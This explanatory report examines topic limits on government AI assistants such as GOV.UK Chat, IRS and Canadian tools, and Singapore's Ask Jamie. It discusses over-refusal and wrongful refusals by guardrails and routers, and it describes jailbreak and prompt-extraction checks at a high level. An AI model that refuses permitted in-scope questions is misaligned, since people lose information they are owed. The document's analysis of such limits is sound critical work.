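# Legitimate limits on topics for government-deployed AI assistants

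## Public agencies' AI assistants and the limits placed on them

A public assistant is an AI assistant that a public agency offers to the public under its own name. People can ask it about taxes, benefits, visas or driving licences in their own words at any hour. Every public assistant leaves some questions unanswered. Its scope is the set of questions the agency intends it to answer, and a topic limit is any rule or design choice that stops it from answering on a subject. Many topic limits are uncontroversial, such as one that stops a tax agency's assistant from recommending restaurants. Others affect whether a person hears about a benefit, a deadline or an official mistake. For these, it matters who set the limit, why they set it, and whether the person asking can tell it exists.

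### From scripted bots to language models

The first widely used public assistants in the United States were scripted. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles visas and naturalisation, launched one called Emma in December 2015, when its call centres were taking more than a million calls a month. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky 2023) describes Emma as a "sorting" model. The software interprets a typed question, assigns it to a category, and returns the stored answer for that category along with a web page. A user who types "Where is my visa?" gets a list of visa types, and choosing the fiancé visa opens the page about it. By the agency's own count, Emma had responded to more than 35 million inquiries from over 11 million users by 2020, but calls to the call centres did not fall much.

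The US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant gives users less freedom. A taxpayer picks a topic from a menu and works through a series of fixed questions, and the tool then displays an "answer", such as that an expense is not deductible. IRS officials told Blank and Osofsky that the tool receives more than two and a half million visits in a typical year.

Agencies build such tools to cope with scarce staff, improve service, and give faster, more consistent guidance, according to *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal body that advises on procedure. High call volumes explain much of the appeal. Some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to the UK government's announcement *Millions to get faster easier access to government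 support*, which also cites research suggesting that an assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions.

Newer public assistants run on large language models, which compose a fresh reply to each question. GOV.UK Chat, which answers from the British government's published guidance, officially opened to users of the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, the Government Digital Service (2026) counted more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions during the preceding seven weeks of quiet release. In Canada, the Revenue Agency's chatbot Charlie had received more than 18 million questions by late 2025, iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports. The agency replaced the original rule-based Charlie with a generative version in November 2025. The US government's America.gov assistant followed on 29 September 2026, with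 a collection of more than 29,000 official sources, according to Oberoi (2026) in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*.

The change of technology also changes how topics are limited. A scripted bot covers only the subjects somebody has written into it, so all others are excluded by default. Staff can read all of its answers in advance, and ACUS recommended that agencies publish them. A language model can produce fluent text on almost any subject, including those the agency knows nothing about, so its limits have to be set deliberately, and nobody can list everything it might say.

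### Explicit and silent limits

Some limits are explicit. The agency names a subject and has the assistant decline it, so users at least know about the limit, even if they dislike it. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that America.gov told a reporter it does not provide "campaign or party information or political commentary".

An agency sets a silent limit when it leaves a topic out of an assistant without telling users. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant had 55 topics in January 2021, and the IRS tries to pick topics simple enough to need no lengthy legal analysis. That policy is defensible, but a taxpayer with a harder problem won't find it on the menu and can't tell whether the law doesn't address it, the IRS has no view on it, or the tool doesn't cover it. Leaving a page out of the documents an assistant draws its answers from has the same effect.

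A confident and seemingly complete answer can still omit important information. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma whether permanent residents can leave the United States for eight months. Emma replied that a trip of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". This is correct, but an absence of six months to a year can break the continuous residence that a person needs to become a citizen. That warning was on another page, several steps away. The omission occurred because the software had filed the question under permanent residence and answered only within that category, not because anyone at USCIS had banned the subject of citizenship.

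A silent limit may be accidental, but it still meets the definition of a topic limit because the person asking ends up equally uninformed. Telling users about scope in advance helps with part of the problem. GOV.UK Chat explains its purpose and scope on the first of three introductory screens, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). A short screen can describe in general what the collection holds, but it cannot warn a user that a particular page is missing.

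### The grounds for a limit

Agencies exclude topics for different reasons, and a reason that justifies one limit may not justify another. The table groups limits by reason, with an invented question for each.

| Ground | Example question | Why an agency might decline |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the agency's remit | To a tax agency: "How do I renew my passport?" | Another body decides the matter and knows the current rules |
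| No reliable source | "What will the childcare allowance be in three years?" | No official text settles it, so the model would be guessing |
| Advice on a person's own case | "Should I appeal against my benefit decision?" | The answer turns on facts and judgement that the assistant lacks |
| Party politics and opinion | "Which party has the better tax plan?" | Public bodies are supposed to serve supporters of every party |
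| Safety and crime | "How do I get undeclared goods past customs?" | The answer would help someone do harm |
| Privacy and secrecy | "Does my neighbour claim disability benefit?" | The law protects the information |
| Protection of the agency from embarrassment | "How often does your helpline give wrong answers?" | The true answer reflects badly on the agency |

The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. The hardest to draw is probably the one around advice on a person's own case. The Government Digital Service states that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice", yet people use government services to deal with their own circumstances, and a reply about who qualifies for childcare support is close to advice for the parent who asked. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that some pilot users wanted an adviser with access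 to their personal records. The service does not currently offer that, and the team is working on ways to hand such users over to departmental staff. There is stronger evidence of the need for limits based on safety and crime. In the same pilots, there were 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and its safeguards stopped all of them.

Embarrassment is the ground that people usually regard as illegitimate. The other six can at least claim to serve the public, whereas this one serves officials against the interests of the people who pay for the assistant. The objection applies when an agency suppresses a true, relevant and in-scope answer because it is awkward. It does not apply to a check that stops an assistant from inventing a scandal about its own minister, because that check blocks a falsehood, even though it also protects the agency from embarrassment.

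An agency is unlikely to publish a rule against awkward questions, so limits on them tend to be presented as something else. For example, a user might ask how often the agency's helpline gives wrong answers. If an auditor has measured the error rate but the agency leaves the audit out of the assistant's document collection, the assistant can truthfully say it found no source. The agency could also class the question as political or as outside a remit of "services and information". In each case, the user sees the same polite refusal that a legitimate limit would produce.

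It can be hard to tell from outside why a government assistant refuses a question, as America.gov shows. Its assistant at first contradicted President Trump on who had won the 2020 presidential election, but the day after launch it answered some users who asked by refusing to give "political commentary". Lotz quotes a former government technology official who offered several innocent explanations, including chance variation, and an independent evaluator who thought political alignment was also possible. The assistant's configuration is not public, and the cause remains unknown.

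### Why an agency is not in a company's position

Public agencies' AI assistants are not comparable to private companies' chatbots in several respects. A bank or a shop can restrict its chatbot to its own products, or tell it never to discuss a competitor, and it rarely owes anyone an explanation. Several agencies have nevertheless openly modelled their tools on private customer service.

A public agency has only the powers that the law gives it, whereas a company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. This supports some topic limits, since a tax authority has no mandate to run a general-knowledge service. It also means that an agency cannot treat its assistant as private property and drop subjects at will. Many agencies are also responsible for informing people. *Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) describes the duty of many US federal agencies to explain the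 law and help the public understand how it applies, as well as to enforce it. Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, similarly said in *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) that the tax agency "has a duty to help" people meet their obligations and access benefits.

An agency is also often the only authority on its own rules. It designs the forms, sets the procedures and makes the first decision on each case. Courts can overrule it, but few people get that far. Most people have no lawyer to check an official summary against the statute, and Blank and Osofsky conclude that for them the agency's explanation is "practically binding", whatever its formal status. Omissions have a similar effect, because a person who never hears of an exception will act as though it did not exist.

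Someone with a question about an immigration file or a tax bill cannot switch governments the way a customer can usually switch companies when a chatbot is unhelpful, and the other routes to an answer may be poor. In early 2022 a caller to the IRS had about a one in nine chance of getting through, according to an NPR report that Blank and Osofsky cite. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* notes that people who cannot afford a lawyer or tax preparer are the most likely to use automated guidance and the least able to spot an error in it.

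A business may aim its service at profitable customers, but an agency has to serve everyone its rules affect. A topic limit can look neutral and still treat people unequally. If an assistant covers only simple tax questions, for example, people with complicated affairs still have to queue on the phone while others get help at any hour. The channel can also limit who has access. GOV.UK Chat launched only in a smartphone app, although the guidance behind it is open to anyone with a web browser.

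### Wrong answers and missing answers

People treat what a public agency tells them as authoritative, so a wrong answer from its AI assistant does more damage than a wrong answer from a stranger. This is a reason to keep the assistant's scope narrow, and the standard warning is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave business owners wrong answers about the law. But there is also reason to widen the scope, because people are owed the information and may have nowhere else to get it.

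In March 2026 the Government Digital Service reported that GOV.UK Chat had reached 90% accuracy, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark, and that it answered 88% of questions within scope. If the accuracy score covers only answered questions, roughly 79 in every 100 in-scope questions received an accurate reply, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. Many of the inaccurate replies were incomplete rather than false, since assessors marked an answer down if it missed part of the question. The team could probably reduce the number of inaccurate replies by having the assistant decline whenever it is in doubt, but it would then withhold some accurate answers too.

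An assistant that covers more topics tends to get not only more questions but harder ones, where the guidance is thin, the law is unsettled or the answer depends on the facts. When Blank and Osofsky answered the Interactive Tax Assistant's yes-or-no questions as a car salesman hoping to become a manager, it told them that tuition for a business degree was deductible. The IRS has fought such claims in court, winning some cases and losing others. A tool limited to filing deadlines would have avoided that mistake, but it could not have helped the salesman with his question.

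A narrow scope does not guarantee accuracy. When Canada's auditor general tested the rule-based Charlie, it answered two of six questions correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five of six, according to the parliamentary committee record on openparliament.ca. The test was very small, but it suggests that tight scripting alone does not make a tool safe. In Britain, by contrast, the Government Digital Service found that GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

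The harm done by declining a question also depends on where the person goes next. An agency that regards refusal as the cautious choice assumes that the person can get a better answer elsewhere, usually from its own telephone line. The same Canadian audit tested such a line. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that fewer than one in five callers asking about personal income tax got an accurate answer from a live agent.

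## How a topic limit works inside an assistant

A modern public assistant usually enforces a topic limit through several components, any of which can stop a question or remove the material needed to answer it. GOV.UK Chat is a good example because the team that built it has published much of the design.

In November 2024, when the team was about to test GOV.UK Chat on business users, Booth (2024) reported in *Government website gets a chatbot helper, but beware of 'hallucinations'* that it would not explain the corporation tax regime or say whether Rishi Sunak was better than Keir Starmer. Most people would expect a government service to stay out of a contest between party leaders, but business owners need to ask about corporation tax, which companies pay on their profits. Several parts of the system could have produced the corporation tax refusal, and most of them remain in the current version.

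### The collection

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model passages found in a chosen collection and an instruction to answer from them. The assistant cannot use pages outside the collection. In October 2025 GOV.UK had more than 700,000 pages and the collection held about 100,000, according to *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's official record of how the tool works. By May 2026 the Government Digital Service was describing the collection as 80,000 pages of guidance.

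So at least six pages in seven never reach the assistant. The main reason is privacy. Software checks each page's labels, such as its document type, and drops whole types that are likely to contain personal data. It also drops content that the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot, a much looser criterion. Dropping whole types is a cautious way to protect privacy, but it also removes harmless pages. If the filter removed tribunal decisions because they name people, for instance, it would also remove the legal reasoning in them.

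Other gaps have little to do with privacy. In the 2024 pilot, the assistant did not use the manuals in which HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, explains how it interprets tax law. The accountants' body ICAEW noted this in *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) and warned that it might make the tool less useful to businesses with complex queries. The missing manuals could explain why an assistant would struggle with a detailed question about corporation tax, but probably not why it would refuse to explain the tax at all. GOV.UK also carries 13,577 speeches, according to the Government Digital Service's *Document type*. A speech is not guidance, so someone who asks what a minister promised last week may get no answer, even though the text is on the same website.

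The assistant has no access to separate government sites, such as the one that publishes official statistics, or to services such as Universal Credit (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice*). Staff can remove a single page from the collection by adding its identifier to a list (Government Digital Service, *Excluding content from the index*). Each page format also needs its own parser, code that cuts a page into passages, before its pages can enter the collection (Government Digital Service, *Message Queue consumption*). A subject can therefore be missing because nobody has written the parser for its pages.

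These gaps are hard to notice, even for the people who run the service. The search returns the nearest passages it has, the model finds no answer in them, and every later component works as designed.

### Checks on the question

When a user sends a question, software first compares it with patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and payment card numbers. If it finds a match, it rejects the question and tells the user. The patterns are crude. Any text with an @ in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and any run of 16 digits counts as a card number. A business owner who wants to know whether a message about corporation tax really came from the tax office would have to leave out the sender's email address, which is the most useful detail. Names have no fixed shape, so many will get past the patterns. The team relies on a later check on the draft answer to catch personal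 data that the patterns miss.

Another check looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. It is a guardrail, meaning a check that can block a question or a draft answer. A language model reads the question and returns a pass or a fail, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The system's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts in the pilots, but that count covers only hostile questions, and a check could stop every attack while also blocking many innocent people. The check also looks for attempts to expose the assistant's hidden instructions. The question "What are you not allowed to tell me about tax?" might look like such an attempt, but a citizen would also ask it to find out about a topic limit.

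A question that passes goes to the router, which sorts it by type to determine how the system handles it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a language model that picks from a predefined set of response strategies based on what the user seems to want. Greetings and requests for advice have separate strategies, and questions that GOV.UK content can answer go on to the search. If the router misclassifies a request for information as a request for advice, the user may get no answer even when the right page is in the collection.

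An outside test gives some idea of where that line falls. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes how LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, tested the assistant in May 2026. One tester mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked whether a heating payment had to go back. The assistant answered no without qualification, which was right only if the person's total income, including anything besides the pension, was within a £35,000 threshold. Evidently a personal question can get past the rule against advice, so the rule must depend on something finer than whether users mention their own affairs.

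The corporation tax question may have failed because of its wording. In the web pilot, the Government Digital Service found that some people phrased questions in ways the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team has since added clarifying questions for ambiguous requests. If a user asks about the "regime" today, the assistant might ask whether they mean the rates, the deadlines or how to register.

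### Retrieval and the system prompt

Software splits each page at its headings, which turns about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 chunks of text for the search. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, and the search finds the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. The system then reorders the results using weights for different types of document, so that current and relevant material comes first. The answering model receives only the top-ranked chunks.

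A subject can be in the assistant's document collection and still be missing from the answer. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, looked at 200 real exchanges from a retrieval system connected to all GOV.UK content. One user had asked for the State Pension age. The system replied that it did not have specific information about this and linked to a page where the user could check. This is a wrongful refusal, meaning a refusal of a question within the assistant's scope, although the link was useful. Either the search missed the right passage or the model failed to use it, and the user could not tell which.

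The weights can also give worse results for people with unusual needs. Favouring current pages suits most people, but a business owner settling an old corporation tax bill needs the rate that applied at the time.

The model receives the chosen chunks together with the system prompt, which accompanies every question and contains instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and ignore what the model learned in training. These instructions make invented answers less likely but do not rule them out. In 2024, testers attacking an early version found problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewording the prompt. A model can also follow the instructions too strictly and decline to answer because the chunks cover only part of the question. GOV.UK Chat now gives partial answers in such cases. The team says it prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one.

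### The check on the draft answer

After the model writes a draft, another call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules. This check either clears the draft or returns the numbers of the rules it breaks. The published examples of excluded content are personal data, advice on anything illegal and "political rhetoric". The official record adds advice, language, tone and quality. Users see the draft only after it passes, which is one reason they wait an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. Showing the text as the model writes it tested well, but the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails.

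The team settled on this arrangement in July 2024 and recorded its reasoning in the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). It considered three designs:

- **A separate model call for each rule.** This would be transparent and flexible, since the team could see which rule had failed and use a different model for each. It would also be slower and more expensive.
- **One call with all the rules in a single prompt.** This would be quicker and cheaper, but less transparent, and a long, complicated prompt might fail.
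- **A fine-tuned model**, meaning one given further training on many examples of questions and answers. The team expected this to be accurate, but it would need a large training set and fresh training later.

The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because its tests had shown good accuracy at a lower cost and the pilot had a deadline. It also decided to show every blocked user the same general message, with no indication of which rule the draft had broken. That was a reasonable shortcut for a trial, but an owner whose corporation tax answer had triggered the rule on political rhetoric would see the same message as one whose answer had triggered the rule on personal data.

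In the same record, the team warned that false positives, which are acceptable answers that the check blocks by mistake, would harm the service by "constricting functionality" and needed particular attention. The team was less concerned about inappropriate answers getting through, because the pilot was closed to the general public.

Invented figures show why the warning matters. Suppose that one draft in 100 breaks a rule, and that the check catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 drafts, it would correctly block 95 and wrongly block 198. Although the check would be right about 98% of the time, about two-thirds of the blocked answers would have been fine. That share grows as forbidden content becomes rarer, and most people who consult a government website are not looking for it.

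The check can also pass an answer it should stop. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and it replied that none would. But tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. An answer like that contains no personal data or politics, and its tone is polite.

### Limits that come with the model

Some limits would remain even if the agency removed all of its own checks. Companies that make language models train them to refuse certain requests, and their usage policies restrict what customers may do with them. In October 2025 GOV.UK Chat ran on Claude Sonnet 4, made by the American company Anthropic. The Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the assistant runs on the same model as Anthropic's own chatbot. The Government Digital Service did no further training, so the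 assistant kept whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the model.

A limit inherited from a model's training is awkward for a public body because nobody in government chose it for this purpose. A model trained to treat questions about drugs cautiously might refuse to tell a pharmacist how to get a licence to store them, although the answer is ordinary official guidance. Inherited limits can also change without any decision about topics, because each new model may refuse a slightly different set of questions. The 2024 check used an OpenAI model, the present system uses Anthropic's, and the team has built the service so that it can move to new models as they appear.

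Anthropic has also had some part in the agency's own checks. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that the team had worked with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to put guardrails in place (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The published pilot figures do not separate refusals by the underlying model from refusals by the agency's checks, so the model's share is unknown. It may be small, since most questions about tax and driving do not involve the subjects that model makers worry about.

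### What the pilots measured

The team built its first prototype in July 2023 and tried it on hundreds of invited users later that year. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Two larger pilots followed, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app.

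| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Sessions with users | 99 remote tests of five timed tasks each; 15 week-long diaries, with 30 hours of interviews and observation | 12 people observed; 144 people compared answer speeds and response modes |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338, all to in-scope questions |

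The accuracy score, which rose from 76% to 90%, measures the quality of the answers. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers and passed only those that met every standard for published GOV.UK content. LITRG's own trial suggested a lower figure for tax, though it used a much smaller sample.

The 88% answer rate for in-scope questions matters more for topic limits, because the other 12% includes any wrongful refusals. A shortfall of that size can occur even if no single component is strict. If four components each wrongly stopped 3% of in-scope questions, independently of one another, about 88.5% would get through (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). These figures are also invented, but they show why a team that inspects each component separately might find nothing wrong.

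The answer rate also depends on how the assessors define scope. If they count a question as in scope only when the collection contains the answer, removing the page that answers a question puts that question out of scope. The rate does not fall, so a silent limit of this sort would not show up in the statistics. The 1,338 questions reviewed in the app pilot were about half of all those asked, and it is unclear from the published account whether the rest were out of scope or just not reviewed. If they were out of scope, topic limits affected far more conversations than a reader would infer from the 88%.

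User opinion has changed less than accuracy. In the survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, which is close to the result for the 2023 prototype. If those percentages come from the 45 responses in the table, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether users' opinion improved.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and routers

An assistant can recognise an out-of-scope question, or choose an answer, in several ways. The oldest is to look for particular words. Ask Jamie, which Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) launched in 2014, shows what can go wrong. It ran on 70 agency websites and began taking questions about Covid-19 in February 2020, according to GovTech's *Responding to COVID-19 With Tech*. Its developers had trained it on past exchanges between citizens and officials, and GovTech described it as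 proficient at identifying keywords.

In October 2021 a user told Ask Jamie that their daughter had tested positive for Covid and asked what to do. The chatbot recommended condoms or abstinence for the duration of a female partner's pregnancy. Malay Mail (2021) reported that screenshots spread online and that the health ministry disabled the chatbot on its website on 4 October. Another user asked about antigen rapid tests and got advice on polio vaccines, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MOH suspends 'Ask Jamie' chatbot for misaligned responses to COVID-19 queries*.

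Words such as "tested positive" probably matched a stored answer about a different infection. The advice would make sense for a virus that can harm a pregnancy. If so, the official guidance was sound and only the matching failed. Ask Jamie could pass difficult questions to staff, but that did not help here because the system handles a wrongly matched question like an easy one. Restricting an assistant to approved text controls what it can say but does not ensure that it gives the text to the right person. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that Singapore was testing a new government chatbot in August 2026, and that the agencies behind it stressed that it would not replace helplines.

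Word lists and patterns are still useful for detecting things with a fixed form, such as card numbers, which is how GOV.UK Chat uses them. They are fast, need little computing power and give the same result every time, and anybody who can read the list can predict what it will block. However, they are poor at recognising subjects. A filter on the word "party" would catch a question about party leaders, but also one about a street party or a third party's insurance.

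A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples how to sort questions. It can recognise a subject in words that nobody put on a list. It typically produces a score, so the agency can choose the score at which to block a question and measure how many wrongful refusals each choice would cause. Because the classifier depends on its examples, it may misjudge questions from people who write differently if those examples come mostly from confident writers of standard English. When the scope changes, somebody has to collect new examples and retrain it.

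A model-based router like the one in GOV.UK Chat needs no training set of its own. Staff describe the question types in ordinary language and can add a new one in an afternoon. The router works well on oddly phrased questions and on questions that refer back to earlier messages. However, each decision requires a call to a large model, which takes time and costs money. The router may not always classify the same question the same way, and replacing the underlying model can change how it classifies questions even if nobody has edited the descriptions.

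Governments have produced little direct evidence on which method causes fewer wrongful refusals. The 2024 decision on output guardrails could have produced some, but the team did only preliminary work on a fine-tuned model and noted that no evidence-based comparison would be available. A mixture seems sensible for most agencies, with patterns for fixed formats, a classifier where the scope is stable and examples are plentiful, and a router where questions are varied. Agencies need to test any method with ordinary in-scope questions before launch, because testing with attacks alone will not reveal wrongful refusals.

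### Who can see each layer

British government policy is that new source code should be open. In January 2025 the GOV.UK Chat team decided to publish the assistant's code but keep the prompts and some of the configuration in a private repository. According to the Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), testing had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contain inflammatory language, as examples of what the assistant should avoid, and the team worried that publishing them could damage its reputation.

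| Layer | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Collection | The settings for which types of document go in, but not the list of single pages that staff have removed |
| Personal-data filter | The main kinds of pattern it looks for |
| Check for jailbreaks | Its purpose and its pass-or-fail result, but not its prompt |
| Router | Simplified examples of its question types |
| Retrieval | Links to the pages used in an answer, but not the passages that the search passed over |
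| System prompt | Its general aims, but not its wording |
| Check on the draft answer | A few example categories, but not the full rules |
| The model's own refusals | What Anthropic publishes, and how the same model behaves elsewhere |

Security is a strong reason to hide the prompt that detects jailbreaks, since an attacker could practise against it. It is a weaker reason to hide a plain list of excluded subjects. The team has already named "political rhetoric" as a category on a public page without any obvious harm, and a citizen could learn a good deal from the rest of the list. Privacy may justify hiding the list of removed pages, because it would direct people to pages containing personal data. Concern about reputation justifies the least secrecy, because the team could describe a rule in neutral words without printing the offensive examples.

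In January 2025 the private material came to about 80 kilobytes, enough for some 13,000 words of plain text. To keep it private, the team removed the earlier history of the code that referred to it, so outsiders cannot trace how those early rules developed. They also cannot install the public code as it stands to see what it refuses, because installation requires access to the private package, according to the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat*.

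Officials can see more than the person asking the question, who sees only the reply on the screen. The Government Digital Service's *Support GOV.UK Chat* explains that departments have a web version for testing and that the Chat team has an administrative site for observing how people use the service. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, along with the individual model responses behind them. The team could probably use those records to find out within minutes why the assistant had refused a question about corporation tax.

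## When an agency may leave a subject out: powers, reasons and notice

Agency staff can often find out from their own records why a public assistant refused a question. Administrative law, the rules by which courts control public bodies, determines whether the agency was entitled to set the limit. The closest decided cases concern web pages and online tools, so applying them to an assistant requires some reasoning by analogy.

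### What a court would ask

In the United States, the main source of law is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute under which courts set aside federal agency action that exceeds the agency's powers or is "arbitrary and capricious". State law governs city agencies such as New York's and applies broadly similar tests. English judges developed their own grounds for review case by case.

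A court would ask whether the agency had power over the subject at all. The US Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. In England, the judge in *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings* (1995), a case about a council's ban on deer hunting, ruled that a public body needs positive legal authority for whatever it does. Ministers have more freedom because the Crown has some general administrative powers that need no statute, probably including the power to publish information. This test usually favours an agency that declines a subject outside its remit, but it becomes a problem for the government when someone outside the agency dictates the limit.

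The purpose of a limit also affects whether it is lawful. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), a minister refused to send milk producers' complaints to a committee, partly because he might then have to act on its report. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the aims of the statute, and one judge thought that fear of trouble in Parliament was enough by itself to make the refusal unlawful. Leaving out a topic to avoid embarrassment is close to this. The American equivalent is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which forbids an agency to rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected an official reason it found contrived, so an agency that labels an awkward question "political" takes a legal risk if its files show another motive.

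English courts also follow the *Wednesbury* case (1947), which requires a public body to ignore irrelevant considerations and forbids decisions that no reasonable authority could reach. In the *GCHQ* case (1984), Lord Diplock renamed the second part "irrationality" and set a very high threshold for it, so few topic limits would fail on irrationality alone.

The two systems differ most over reasons. Under *State Farm*, an American agency must satisfactorily explain how the facts it found connect to its choice, and the court judges the reasons the agency had at the time. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993) requires them where fairness demands it. An English agency could therefore leave a page out of its assistant's collection without explaining itself. If someone sued and the agency still offered no reason, *Padfield* would allow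 the court to infer that it had no good one.

English law also has a rule against rigid policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy so long as officials would listen to anyone with something new to say. A guardrail gives users no such hearing, but refusing to answer a question is not the same as refusing a grant, so the rule probably matters only where people can get a decision solely through the assistant. American courts accept general rules of this kind more readily.

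Both systems give some protection to people who have relied on an agency. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside a decision to end an immigration programme, partly because officials had not considered the people who had come to rely on it. English law protects a "legitimate expectation", and in *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a few severely disabled patients could stay in their home for life. Readers of a public website would find it much harder to show that they had been made such a promise.

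An English agency may have to consult before a change if it has promised to or has always done so. It also risks acting unlawfully if it applies an unpublished rule that contradicts a published one. The Supreme Court found the Home Office's secret detention policy unlawful partly for that reason in *R (Lumba) v Home Secretary* (2011). An agency whose scope statement lists housing benefit while an unpublished rule blocks questions about it would make a similar mistake, though with far less at stake than a person's liberty. American federal law has a specific notice duty for information products, which became important in 2025.

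### Doctors for America v. OPM

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to remove messages that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology" and to report on their progress within 120 days. In a memo of 29 January, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal personnel policy, gave every agency until 5 p.m. on 31 January to take down websites and social media accounts carrying such messages. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its own instruction to staff on the day of that deadline.

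Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration removed web pages and datasets on HIV, contraception, risky behaviour among teenagers and the design of clinical trials. Some pages had been public for decades. Nobody gave notice, and the CDC's only explanation was a line it later added to its website about complying with the president's orders.

Doctors for America, an association of health professionals, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 4 February. In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), Judge John Bates described how losing the pages affected two of the association's members. One was dealing with a chlamydia outbreak at a Chicago high school and had lost the CDC guidance she used daily. The other had 20-minute appointments with patients who depended on pre-booked transport, so searching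 for alternatives left her less time to treat them. On 11 February Bates ordered the agencies to restore the listed pages before midnight. He let the order lapse two weeks later, after the agencies promised to keep the pages up during their review.

In the main ruling, in early July, Bates found that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to remove anything. The government maintained that the memo was only guidance, but Bates treated it as a command, as HHS had. Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* (2025) reports that he pointed to its eleven specific tasks, its emphasised deadline and its requirement to report back.

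Bates also found the memo and the HHS instruction arbitrary and capricious. The file contained almost no reasoning beyond references to the executive order, and nothing to explain the two-day deadline. Staff had deleted entire pages when they could have changed a word. No one had weighed the interests of the doctors who relied on the material, although the agencies had spent years promoting it to them. The government argued that this reliance was too "unidentified and unproven" to count, an argument Bates called "beyond the pale".

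The government's broadest argument was that it may choose its own message. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) opened with a Supreme Court passage saying that a government "naturally chooses what to say and what not to say". The department warned that a ruling for the doctors would make private parties and courts "the de facto webmasters" of government sites. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*, Bates agreed that the government remains free to say what it wants, including about gender, but wrote that it must respect the limits of authority and the procedures that Congress has laid down. This seems right, because the passage comes from a free-speech case, and the freedom to choose a message does not excuse an agency from a statute on how to make decisions.

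In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the court granted a limited remedy. Its order of 2 July cancelled both documents and sent them back to the agencies. HHS had to restore only the pages that the plaintiffs had listed as ones they relied on, and only if staff had removed or changed them because of the two documents. The government won the separate claim against the removals themselves. Bates also refused to forbid a future removal policy, so officials could adopt one with better reasons.

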